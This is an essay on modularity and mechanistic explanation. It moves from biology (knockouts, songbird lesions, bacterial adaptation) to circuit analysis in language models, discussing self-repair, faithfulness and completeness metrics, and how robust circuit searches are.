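Simon used a story about two watchmakers to argue that evolved systems are probably nearly decomposable. One holds every piece in place until the watch is finished, and the other builds stable units and then combines them. Suppose a watch has 100 pieces, with a 1% chance of interruption as each is added. The first watchmaker finishes a watch on only 37% of attempts. The second finishes a ten-piece unit on 90% of attempts and, if interrupted, loses only the work on that unit. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, acknowledge the objection that watches don't reproduce and evolution doesn't assemble organisms piece by piece. They think Simon's point still holds because organisms can repair or regulate nearly decomposable parts without disturbing the others.

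Separable parts also make a system easier to figure out. Simon imagined a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief trying whole combinations would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average, but only about 500 if a defect made it possible to test each dial separately.

Near-decomposability is different from modularity under intervention. If a builder removed the insulation between the rooms, all four cubicles would exchange heat quickly and the building would no longer be nearly decomposable. But each cubicle's temperature would still depend on the temperatures next to it, and someone could hold one cubicle at 18 degrees without changing that rule for the others. Near-decomposability also limits compensation, because an organism can make up for a lost part only if other parts respond to the loss.

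### When an explanation is less mechanical

Woodward argues that explanations can be more or less mechanical, depending on how far they show three features, including modularity and links inside the system that are more stable than the overall relation they explain. His example is a contraption that turns the page of a book in 13 steps. If each step worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would work only 51% of the time, so describing the steps replaces one fragile relation with 13 more stable ones.

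The third feature is fine-tuned organization, which means the outcome depends on the specific parts and their arrangement. The contraption would fail if someone moved the ramp or replaced the mousetrap.

Many biological systems are robust, so their overall behavior can be more reliable than the links that produce it. A dividing cell, for example, forms a spindle that separates its chromosomes. Several pathways contribute to the spindle, and if an experimenter disrupts one, the others still produce it. If three independent pathways each failed 20% of the time and any one were enough, the spindle would fail to form less than 1% of the time. But according to the philosopher John Dupré, the pathways constantly modify one another, so none of them is a separate backup. Woodward thinks such cases call for less mechanical explanations.

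His other example is how bacteria adapt to chemicals that attract them. A new level of attractant changes their movement, but the movement soon returns to normal even though the attractant remains. In a model by Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler, an enzyme called CheR adds methyl groups to the bacterium's receptors at a constant rate, while the rate of removal depends on how many receptors are active. To use invented numbers, if CheR adds 10 groups per second and the cell removes 2 per second for each active receptor, the number of active receptors settles at 5. If more attractant lowers that number to 3, the cell removes only 6 groups per second, so methyl groups build up until 5 receptors are active again.

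With twice as much CheR, activity would settle at 10 and still return to 10 after a change in attractant. A rival model requires a precise balance of enzymes, so a modest change in CheR would spoil adaptation. Experiments support the robust model.

The robust model is less fine-tuned, but it still describes parts and their interactions. It also seems to be modular, because changing the amount of CheR doesn't change the rule for removing methyl groups. So robustness alone is not evidence against modularity.

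Woodward admits that his restricted use of "mechanical" is largely a matter of convention. Many philosophers now prefer a minimal definition, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for it. According to the encyclopedia, this definition omits Woodward's modularity requirement. Spindle formation counts as a mechanism under the minimal definition, but calling it one no longer implies that changing one part will reveal what that part normally does.

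### Deciding what belongs to a mechanism

Carl Craver's mutual manipulability account, from *Explaining the Brain* (2007), proposes a test for which parts of a system are components of a mechanism. A part qualifies if changing its activity changes the behavior of the whole and changing the behavior of the whole changes the part's activity. For example, making a rat run a maze activates its hippocampus, and disabling the hippocampus impairs the rat's navigation. Blood flow in the brain also rises during mental tasks, but Craver excludes it because preventing the rise doesn't stop people from performing them.

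Changing a whole to affect one of its parts raises two problems, because the part belongs to the whole. A rat's navigation consists partly of activity in its hippocampus, so nobody can change the navigation and have the hippocampal activity change only as a separate effect. "Changing the whole" is also ambiguous, since it could mean making the rat start the maze or making it finish. The philosopher Totte Harinen suggested splitting the behavior into an input and an output, with the part causally between them.

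Weinberger (2017), in *Mechanisms without mechanistic explanation*, argues that this solution removes whatever was distinctive about mechanistic explanation, because the part becomes only a step in a causal chain and calling the chain a higher level adds no new explanatory relation. Studying intermediate steps is still worthwhile because it helps scientists predict whether a cause will have the same effect in other circumstances.

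Weinberger's example is a drug that lowers cholesterol but raises blood pressure, and that may work better at higher blood pressures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

Fall in cholesterol = Drug × (Blood pressure − 100)

Everyone starts with a blood pressure of 120. In one population, the drug raises it to 140 and cholesterol falls by 40. In another, the drug raises it only to 130 and cholesterol falls by 30. The natural direct effect, which is the effect the drug would have if blood pressure stayed at 120, is 20 in both populations. Doctors can therefore predict that if a second drug prevented the rise in blood pressure, the first population would keep half of the benefit.

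This prediction depends on modularity, so it fails if the second drug also changes how the body responds to the first at a given blood pressure. Treating components as intermediate causes therefore clarifies their explanatory value, but it doesn't help explain systems that reorganize.

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) replaced mutual manipulability with a set of matched experiments. The experiments must show that inhibiting the part alters the output, that stimulating it produces the output, and that starting the process activates the part, all within overlapping ranges of activity. They treat passing these tests as sufficient but not necessary for being a component. For example, a person can regulate the concentration of their blood plasma with either kidney, so removing one does not change the concentration, although both are components.

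Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that the new criterion can never show that a part is *not* a component. This makes it less useful than it appears for judging whether an explanation includes irrelevant parts. Their objection matters most for systems whose parts compensate for one another. In these systems, as with B and N in the toy network, only a joint intervention can distinguish a component from an idle part. For example, removing both kidneys has a drastic effect, but removing one kidney and an irrelevant organ does not.

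### Gene knockouts with no visible effect

Geneticists often inactivate, or "knock out", a gene to learn what it does. According to Woodward, a surprisingly large number of knockouts have no noticeable effect on the organism, even when biologists know the gene contributes to a trait. In *Unsimple Truths* (2009), the philosopher Sandra Mitchell discusses Greenspan's example of a gene network that rewires itself after a knockout, and argues that modularity fails when organisms compensate in this way.

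Whether she is right depends on how the organism compensates. A duplicate gene may take over. The biologist Andreas Wagner contrasts this redundancy with "distributed robustness", in which the rest of the system makes up for the loss without a dedicated backup. For example, blocking one part of a metabolic network can increase the flow through others.

Suppose a cell takes in 10 units of a nutrient and converts them by two routes with capacities c₁ and c₂:

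Flow 1 = 10 × c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

Flow 2 = 10 × c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)

With capacities of 3 and 2, the flows are 6 and 4. A knockout that reduces c₁ to 0 sends all 10 units through the second route, and the total doesn't change. A biologist who had written "Flow 2 = 4" would find that blocking the first route changed that equation. The equations with capacities still hold, so modularity failed because the biologist's equation left out the capacities.

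This example supports Kuorikoski's reply, in *Varieties of Modularity for Causal and Constitutive Explanations* (2008), to critics who point out that many ordinary causal systems, such as Cartwright's carburetor, seem to violate the modularity condition. He argues that explanatory models are always models of specific causal structures, never of whole systems, and that a model's modularity properties determine what it can explain. The model with fixed flows can explain how much each route contributes in an intact cell, but explaining why the knockout has no effect requires the model with capacities.

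The same silent knockout can therefore have at least three explanations, which further experiments could separate.

| How the organism compensates | Further experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| A backup gene takes over | Knock out both genes | The trait disappears or changes |
| More flow takes another route | Reopen the blocked route | The second flow immediately falls from 10 to 4 |
| The network reorganizes | Measure how a third gene affects a fourth, with and without the knockout | The relation between them has changed |

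Only the last row could show a breach of modularity, and even there the change might come from an influence missing from the diagram. Biologists could check by restoring the gene. If the altered relation persisted after every quantity in the model had returned to its old value, the mechanism itself would have changed.

Mitchell is therefore right that compensation undermines the usual inference from a knockout to a gene's normal function. But a knockout with no visible effect is weak evidence that modularity has failed, since redundancy and rerouting can produce the same result. Greenspan's network is also hypothetical, so it illustrates what a failure of modularity would look like but not how often one occurs.

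The timing of an intervention also matters. An organism that lacks a gene from the start of development has had time to adjust before anyone examines it, so its other mechanisms may differ from those of a normal organism. Switching the gene off in an adult would leave less time for adjustment, but experiments on birdsong show that sudden changes have problems of their own.

### Silencing and lesions in songbirds

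In the zebra finch experiments mentioned earlier, which Timothy Otchy and colleagues reported in 2015, temporarily silencing one region of the song system disrupted the birds' singing, which suggests that they need the region. But the birds recovered after permanent lesions to the same region, which suggests that they don't.

Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the effect of sudden silencing on downstream circuits. These circuits function less well without their normal input, so the experiment doesn't isolate what the silenced region does.

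A simplified model shows how this could happen. Suppose a downstream area produces normal song only when its drive is between 8 and 12, where

Drive = Sensitivity × (Input from the region + Input from elsewhere)

In a healthy bird, the sensitivity is 1 and each of the two inputs is a steady 5, so the drive is 1 × (5 + 5) = 10. Silencing the region lowers the drive to 5, and the song breaks down, even though the region's constant signal carried no information about the song. If the downstream area gradually doubles its sensitivity after a lesion, the drive returns to 2 × 5 = 10 and the song recovers.

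In this model, the temporary experiment respects modularity because the equation for the drive stays the same, but it could mislead a researcher into thinking that the region helps compose the song. The lesion shows that the bird can sing without the region, but only after another part of the system has changed. Neither experiment alone establishes the region's normal role, and an intervention that respects modularity may not reveal a part's function.

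Alternatively, the region might normally carry information about the song, and another area might learn to replace it after a lesion. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could silence the region and supply its targets with a constant input of 5. The song should stay normal if the region provides only background drive, but should still break down if the region carries information that the song requires.

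Another experiment could test whether recovery involves a changed mechanism by keeping the region silent until the song recovers and then letting it resume. In the model, the drive would jump to 2 × (5 + 5) = 20 and the song would break down again. If the sensitivity had never changed, the drive would return to 10. Transformer self-repair resembles the second case, because ordinary ablations do not change the weights.

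### Other ways to explain, and what they give up

Scientists can keep a mechanistic explanation but make it local, limiting it to certain conditions. Some genetic relations need few limits. For example, having more than 40 repeats of a certain DNA sequence in the huntingtin gene leads to Huntington's disease across a wide range of environments and genetic backgrounds. Many other links between genes and traits are much less stable, so a biologist might claim only that a gene contributes to a trait in normal adults of one strain. Such a claim can be correct and well tested, but it doesn't predict what will happen in another strain or after a drug blocks the gene permanently.

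**Dynamical explanation.** Instead of following each part, scientists can describe how the state of the whole system changes. Suppose that at every step

New value = 0.5 × Old value + 5

If each value is half the previous one plus 5, a system that starts at 0 moves to 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on, and one that starts at 30 moves to 20, 15, 12.5 and so on. Both approach 10. The rule explains why the system returns to 10 after a disturbance, whichever part caused it. Woodward cites a similar result from a study of 2,773 genes, in which cells that began with different patterns of gene activity eventually reached the same state.

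However, the rule doesn't identify which parts produce the recovery, so a doctor who wanted to stop it would not know which gene to target. Some changes that such explanations describe, such as altering the set of states toward which a system tends, may also not correspond to an intervention on any single variable. Woodward still counts these accounts as explanations because they show how the outcome would differ if the system were different.

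A network explanation appeals to the pattern of connections in a system, which sometimes matters more than what the parts are. If nine of ten species depend only on the tenth, removing a random species leaves the others connected 90% of the time, whether the links represent predation or cooperation. Ecologists have conjectured that networks with a few highly connected members are robust to random extinctions for a similar reason. This kind of explanation covers many systems but gives little detail about how any one of them works. To predict the effect of losing a particular species, an ecologist still needs to know its place in the network and usually what it does there.

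Some mechanists think that accounts with so little detail are incomplete or don't explain at all. Craver calls even Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse a mechanism sketch, because it includes membrane channels that open and close but doesn't specify the molecules responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes the opposing view that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Each side is right about some questions. If any arrangement of species with the same connections would survive, naming the species doesn't help explain survival, but it is essential for deciding which one to protect.

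Researchers can also use conditional decomposition, which means dividing a system into parts and stating how the parts' contributions depend on one another. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the delay, the activity of neurons in a region on both sides of the brain predicted the movement. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, that side's activity was displaced but recovered soon after the silencing ended. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay.

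These results fit two partly redundant modules, each of which can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. This explanation describes both the parts and their interactions, but it requires experiments on combinations of parts. Ten parts that can each be present or absent have 1,024 combinations, and 50 parts have about 10¹⁵. Simon warned that complex systems without a hierarchy of subsystems might largely escape our understanding, because tracing all their interactions would exceed our memory and computing power.

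If a system has 50 parts and no interaction involves more than two of them, 50 single removals and 1,225 double removals are enough to predict the effect of removing any combination of parts. But single and double removals would not reveal that any one of three genes can maintain a trait, because the trait is lost only when all three are removed.

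## What failures of modularity do to circuit explanations

Researchers looking for circuits in language models mostly alter one component at a time, so they can miss a component if others can compensate for it. How much this matters depends on what they claim about the circuit.

### What a circuit claims

The most modest claim about a circuit is that it can produce the behavior while the researcher holds every other component at a reference value. Running the altered network tests this claim. Researchers usually also want to claim that the network produces the behavior in this way when nobody intervenes. They infer each component's normal role from what happens when they alter it, and this inference is sound only if the other components keep working as described during the alteration. People also use circuit diagrams to predict the effects of removing or editing a component, and these predictions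 require the diagram to be modular.

Predicting the effect of a new input is less demanding, because changing the input tokens doesn't replace any of the model's equations. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, it should go wrong when both names appear twice. They added a middle sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the usual prompt. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned the subject instead, the model preferred the wrong name 0.4% of the time. The prediction was correct even though the original description of the circuit had missed that, on these prompts, the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second mention of the correct name.

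### Faithful but incomplete

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let M be the full set of components, and let F(C) be the average logit difference after mean-ablating every component outside C. C \ K means C without the components in K.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every subset K of C.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there is a subset K of the others for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

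A faithful circuit performs about as well as the whole model. A complete circuit also loses about as much performance as the whole model when the same components are removed from both. In a minimal circuit, every component affects performance after at least one such removal.

In the toy network from earlier sections, compensation makes the first two tests give different results. A copies the input, B makes up any shortfall between A's output and 1, and the network outputs the sum of the two. The input is 1, and ablation means setting a component's output to 0.

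| Circuit | Output of the circuit alone | Faithfulness gap | Largest incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Circuit A is incomplete because removing A from it leaves an output of 0, while removing A from the full network makes B restore the output to 1. Circuit B appears to explain the behavior only because the test creates that behavior. B writes nothing in the intact network, but testing B alone requires setting A to 0, which makes B write 1.

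The circuit with both components is minimal, although removing either one alone changes nothing. Once B has been removed as part of K, removing A lowers the output from 1 to 0, and the same holds with A and B swapped. Without K, the minimality test would remove only one component at a time and reject both.

In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a naive version of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers and a few others. The naive circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so it was better by that measure. But when they removed whole classes of heads, or random sets, from both the model and the naive circuit, the model kept much more of its performance.

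The full circuit passed those completeness checks but failed a harder one, in which Wang and colleagues built up K one head at a time to make the incompleteness score as high as possible. Scores for the resulting sets reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers did not explain them. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Including the known backups improved the circuit but did not make it complete.

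### The choice of ablation

F depends on what replaces the ablated components, so all of these scores do too. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the three name movers, the logit difference fell by 5%. When Gong and colleagues later zero-ablated them, it fell by 11%. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* (Joseph Miller and colleagues, 2024) for the findings that scores are sensitive to the ablation method and that a good average can hide failures on individual inputs. The faithfulness formula above can hide such failures because it subtracts one average from another. If a circuit's logit difference is 2 too high on half of the prompts and 2 too low on the other half, the gap is 0.

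Also in 2024, Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that harms the model's performance least. Suppose a component adds 0 to the output on nine inputs in ten and 10 on the tenth. Replacing it with its mean, 1, gives an average error of 1.8, while replacing it with 0 gives an average error of 1, so mean ablation exaggerates the component's importance. Using the best constant removes much of the damage caused only by an odd replacement value. Later components can still respond to the ablation, so a component with a good backup would look unimportant.

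The score also depends on which connections the researcher counts in the circuit. Suppose a head sends information to 50 later components, and a search algorithm selects only one of those connections. Many studies keep the whole head, and therefore all 50 connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation and compare it with edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected connection. In their experiments, source-level evaluation raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

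### Several circuits for one mechanism

Compensation also makes the result of an automated search depend on the order in which the search tests components. A common algorithm, ACDC, goes through the connections in a network and deletes each one whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. A similar search over the components of the toy network would delete whichever of A and B it tested first and keep the other. Two searches that tested A and B in opposite orders would therefore return circuits with no components in common.

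Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether this happens in real language models. They used a copying task in which the model sees five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and must produce the target. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the model's training data, plus a control set that mixed the bands. They ran three searches per condition on each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

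The circuits differed between word-frequency bands, and those for rare words were larger, but these differences do not appear to reflect different mechanisms for rare and common words. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuits improved performance on the other bands too. The connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits that did the same job. The paper calls the apparent difference "phantom specialization" and attributes it to redundant pathways, which make many connections individually dispensable.

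The tests could detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. The tests found the difference both in the circuits' structure and in what the circuits did. However, the study of word frequency would have missed specialization in individual features or token positions.

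They recommend repeating a search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This is a sensible way to find the stable part of a mechanism, but it can discard backups. If half the searches of the toy network returned A and half returned B, neither would appear in a majority of runs. The 99% figure measures how well the shared connections perform by themselves. Someone would have to damage those connections to learn whether the discarded ones take over.

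Competing explanations sometimes contradict each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point to two studies of the same model on the same algorithmic task that proposed inconsistent mechanisms, both of which seemed valid. But circuits that differ only in their connections can still implement the same algorithm. Hu and colleagues therefore suggest looking for what stays constant, citing evidence that the algorithm behind a behavior can persist across training and model size while the components that carry it out change.

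### Saying what the evidence assumes

Lin and Liu criticize the field on the grounds that "Validation is not identification." A faithfulness score measures the result of one intervention. Concluding that the circuit is the mechanism also requires assuming that the circuit includes all the causal pathways, that patching activates no dormant ones, and that the metric captures the behavior. Circuit B in the toy network has a perfect score but violates the first two assumptions.

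In an audit of ten papers, five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions separately, and three more did so in part. The other two were about how such scores mislead. No paper directly tested its assumptions, though three included a partial sensitivity analysis. In a larger audit of 30 abstracts, 19 relied on a score in this way under a strict rule and 26 under a lenient one. The two coders agreed only moderately, so these counts are rough.

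Their proposed standard borrows from econometrics, the field that developed the idea of autonomy. A paper should:

- say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
- name the strategy that supports the claim;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section;
- for each main assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

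Lin and Liu apply this to the indirect object study and unfairly say that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways. Wang and colleagues devoted a section to the backup heads, and they introduced completeness with an example of two parallel circuits, either of which is enough on its own. They also reported that their circuit failed the hardest version of the test. A better criticism is that they didn't say which of their claims about particular heads this failure puts in doubt.

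Hu and colleagues distinguish showing that a component is causally relevant from identifying its causal role, two conclusions that circuit papers often merge. An ablation that changes the output shows that the component is relevant, but the same change may fit several accounts of its role, as in their example of self-repair.

A drop in the logit difference after altering the S-inhibition heads would fit both the idea that they write the correct name themselves and the idea that they steer the name movers. To distinguish these, Wang and colleagues changed only what the name movers' queries received from these heads, and the name movers' attention shifted from the correct name towards the first mention of the subject. This shift is evidence for steering because the other account doesn't predict it.

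### Limiting the claim to one state of the network

One response to failures of modularity is to specify the state of the network in every claim. Gong and colleagues conclude that an explanation of a self-repairing model should describe how causal responsibility shifts when someone disrupts a circuit. For GPT-2 small, a researcher would say that three name movers supply most of the correct name's score in the intact model, and that when they are removed, eight backups and weaker suppression restore most of it.

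This response fits the theory, since Hausman and Woodward defined modularity relative to a range of interventions and background conditions. It is also enough for many purposes. For example, someone who asks why the intact model answered "Mary" doesn't need to know what it would have done without head 9.9.

Claims about the intact model don't transfer to its other states. The circuit has 128 states if each of its seven classes of head is treated as either present or absent. Someone who relied on the description of the intact model to stop it from naming the indirect object would delete the name movers, but the model would still rank the right name above the wrong one. Limiting claims to the intact model is therefore more useful for understanding a model than for editing one.

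### Adding the missing arrows

A researcher can instead add to the circuit diagram the connections through which components respond to one another. Adding enough of them must eventually produce a modular explanation, because the network's full set of equations is modular. If the responses have fixed gains, as Ahmad and colleagues argue, each added connection needs only one number, its gain.

But the diagram grows quickly. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 are in an earlier layer than six of the eight backups, and name mover 10.0 is in an earlier layer than two, so the backups alone need up to 14 arrows. The two negative name movers need up to five more. The remaining backups, 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9, so their outputs can't change when the name movers are ablated. Any change in their effect has to arise later, in the MLPs, other heads or the final normalization.

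Circuits found by automated methods are already too large to read, even without extra arrows. For the copying task, the threshold that Bayat Makou and colleagues chose kept about 1,400 of the 11,467 connections in Pythia-160M and about 2,100 of the 80,581 in Pythia-1.4B.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a way to decide how many arrows are worth having. Drawing on the philosophy of science, they treat simplicity as a virtue that competes with accuracy, and they prefer an explanation that no small change could improve on the score

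log(probability of the data given the explanation) − complexity

Suppose an arrow adds 3 to a diagram's complexity. An arrow from a name mover to a dormant backup doesn't make data from the intact model any more probable, so it should be left out if those are the only data. If the data include ablations and the arrow makes them 50 times as probable, their natural log probability rises by 3.9, which is more than the added complexity, so the arrow should be kept. The best diagram therefore depends on the interventions it has to cover. It also depends on how one measures complexity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that different measures can rank explanations differently.

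### Choosing other units

Attention heads may be the wrong parts to use in a circuit explanation. Woodward's test for a division into parts is whether someone can change one part without changing the rules that govern the others, and there may be no short description of the heads under which they pass.

The most popular alternative is to use features, which sparse autoencoders extract by rewriting a layer's activity as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. A feature may have a single job where a head has several, which would make its description more stable. But the dictionary is not unique. Lin and Liu cite work by Patrick Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. Changing the units also doesn't stop later layers from responding to earlier ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave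 open whether circuits made of features would be less varied than circuits made of heads.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that a network need not have one true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without deciding which level is the real one. On this view, researchers should judge a set of units by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. That seems right, but a decomposition can still be bad. If its units change their described roles whenever someone alters a neighbor, it will support intervention poorly, whatever the purpose.

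Another option is to divide up the weights themselves. Stochastic parameter decomposition, which Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey introduced in 2025, splits a network's weight matrices into many simple components that sum to the original. For each input, it also learns an importance g between 0 and 1 for every component. During training, the method multiplies each component by

m = g + (1 − g) r

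where r is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each component. A component with g = 1 stays intact, and one with g = 0 shrinks by a random amount. The training penalizes any change in the network's output, so the unimportant components must be removable in any amount and any combination.

This requirement is much stricter than faithfulness under one kind of ablation. It would expose two components that cancel each other, because shrinking them by different amounts upsets the balance. It also rules out calling both A and B unimportant in the toy network, since removing both lowers the output to 0. But either one can still count as unimportant if the other stays intact, and pressure to use few components would favor keeping only one. A dormant backup can still go undetected because the method tests the removal of components outside the explanation, while completeness concerns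 the removal of components inside it.

### Training networks with separable parts

Developers could train a network to have separable parts instead of looking for them in an existing one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, groups such methods under "interpretability by design", including training with sparse features, sparse weights and sparse attention. If most weights are zero, each component reads from only a few others, so a complete circuit diagram has fewer arrows. GPT-2 models retrained without normalization are a partial example of this approach, because they lack one of the couplings between components and perform almost as well as the originals.

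If developers train a new network with sparse connections, the explanation applies to that network and not to the one people were using. Sparse connections also don't rule out compensation, since the toy network has only three connections among its variables and still repairs itself completely. Developers would have to train against compensation directly, and they might not want to, because compensation can protect performance. When Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M, performance would have dropped about three times as much without self-repair.

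### Task-specific neurons are a different kind of modularity

Large language models may already have separable parts in another sense. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Largely distinct networks in the human brain support these abilities.

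One study used attribution patching to find the 0.1% of MLP neurons that mattered most for each task. These sets overlapped by 12.9% on average for tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The study then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with their values on an altered version of the problem and tested the model on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average within the same domain and by 2.5% in other domains. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on one replacement value. The separation was sharpest for language neurons, where the intervention lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% in other domains. It was weaker for social reasoning, where the drops were 7.9% and 2.0%.

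This is functional specialization, which is closer to what psychologists and biologists mean by modularity than to the interventionist condition. For example, a network could contain two copies of the toy network, one for each of two tasks. Removing A and B from the first copy destroys the first task and doesn't affect the second, so the copies are specialized. But within the first copy, removing A still makes B rise from 0 to 1, so "B outputs 0" is still a bad description of B. Conversely, a network could use the same neurons for every task while each neuron kept its described role under every ablation.

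The results are closer to evidence for Simon's near-decomposability, with the four domains as the subsystems. This suggests that circuit researchers can often study a language task without tracing the neurons for physical reasoning. But a small loss of accuracy in another domain might mean either that the ablated neurons do nothing there or that other neurons compensated for them. Han and colleagues measured accuracy, which can't distinguish these explanations. Recording whether the remaining neurons contribute differently after the ablation would distinguish them.
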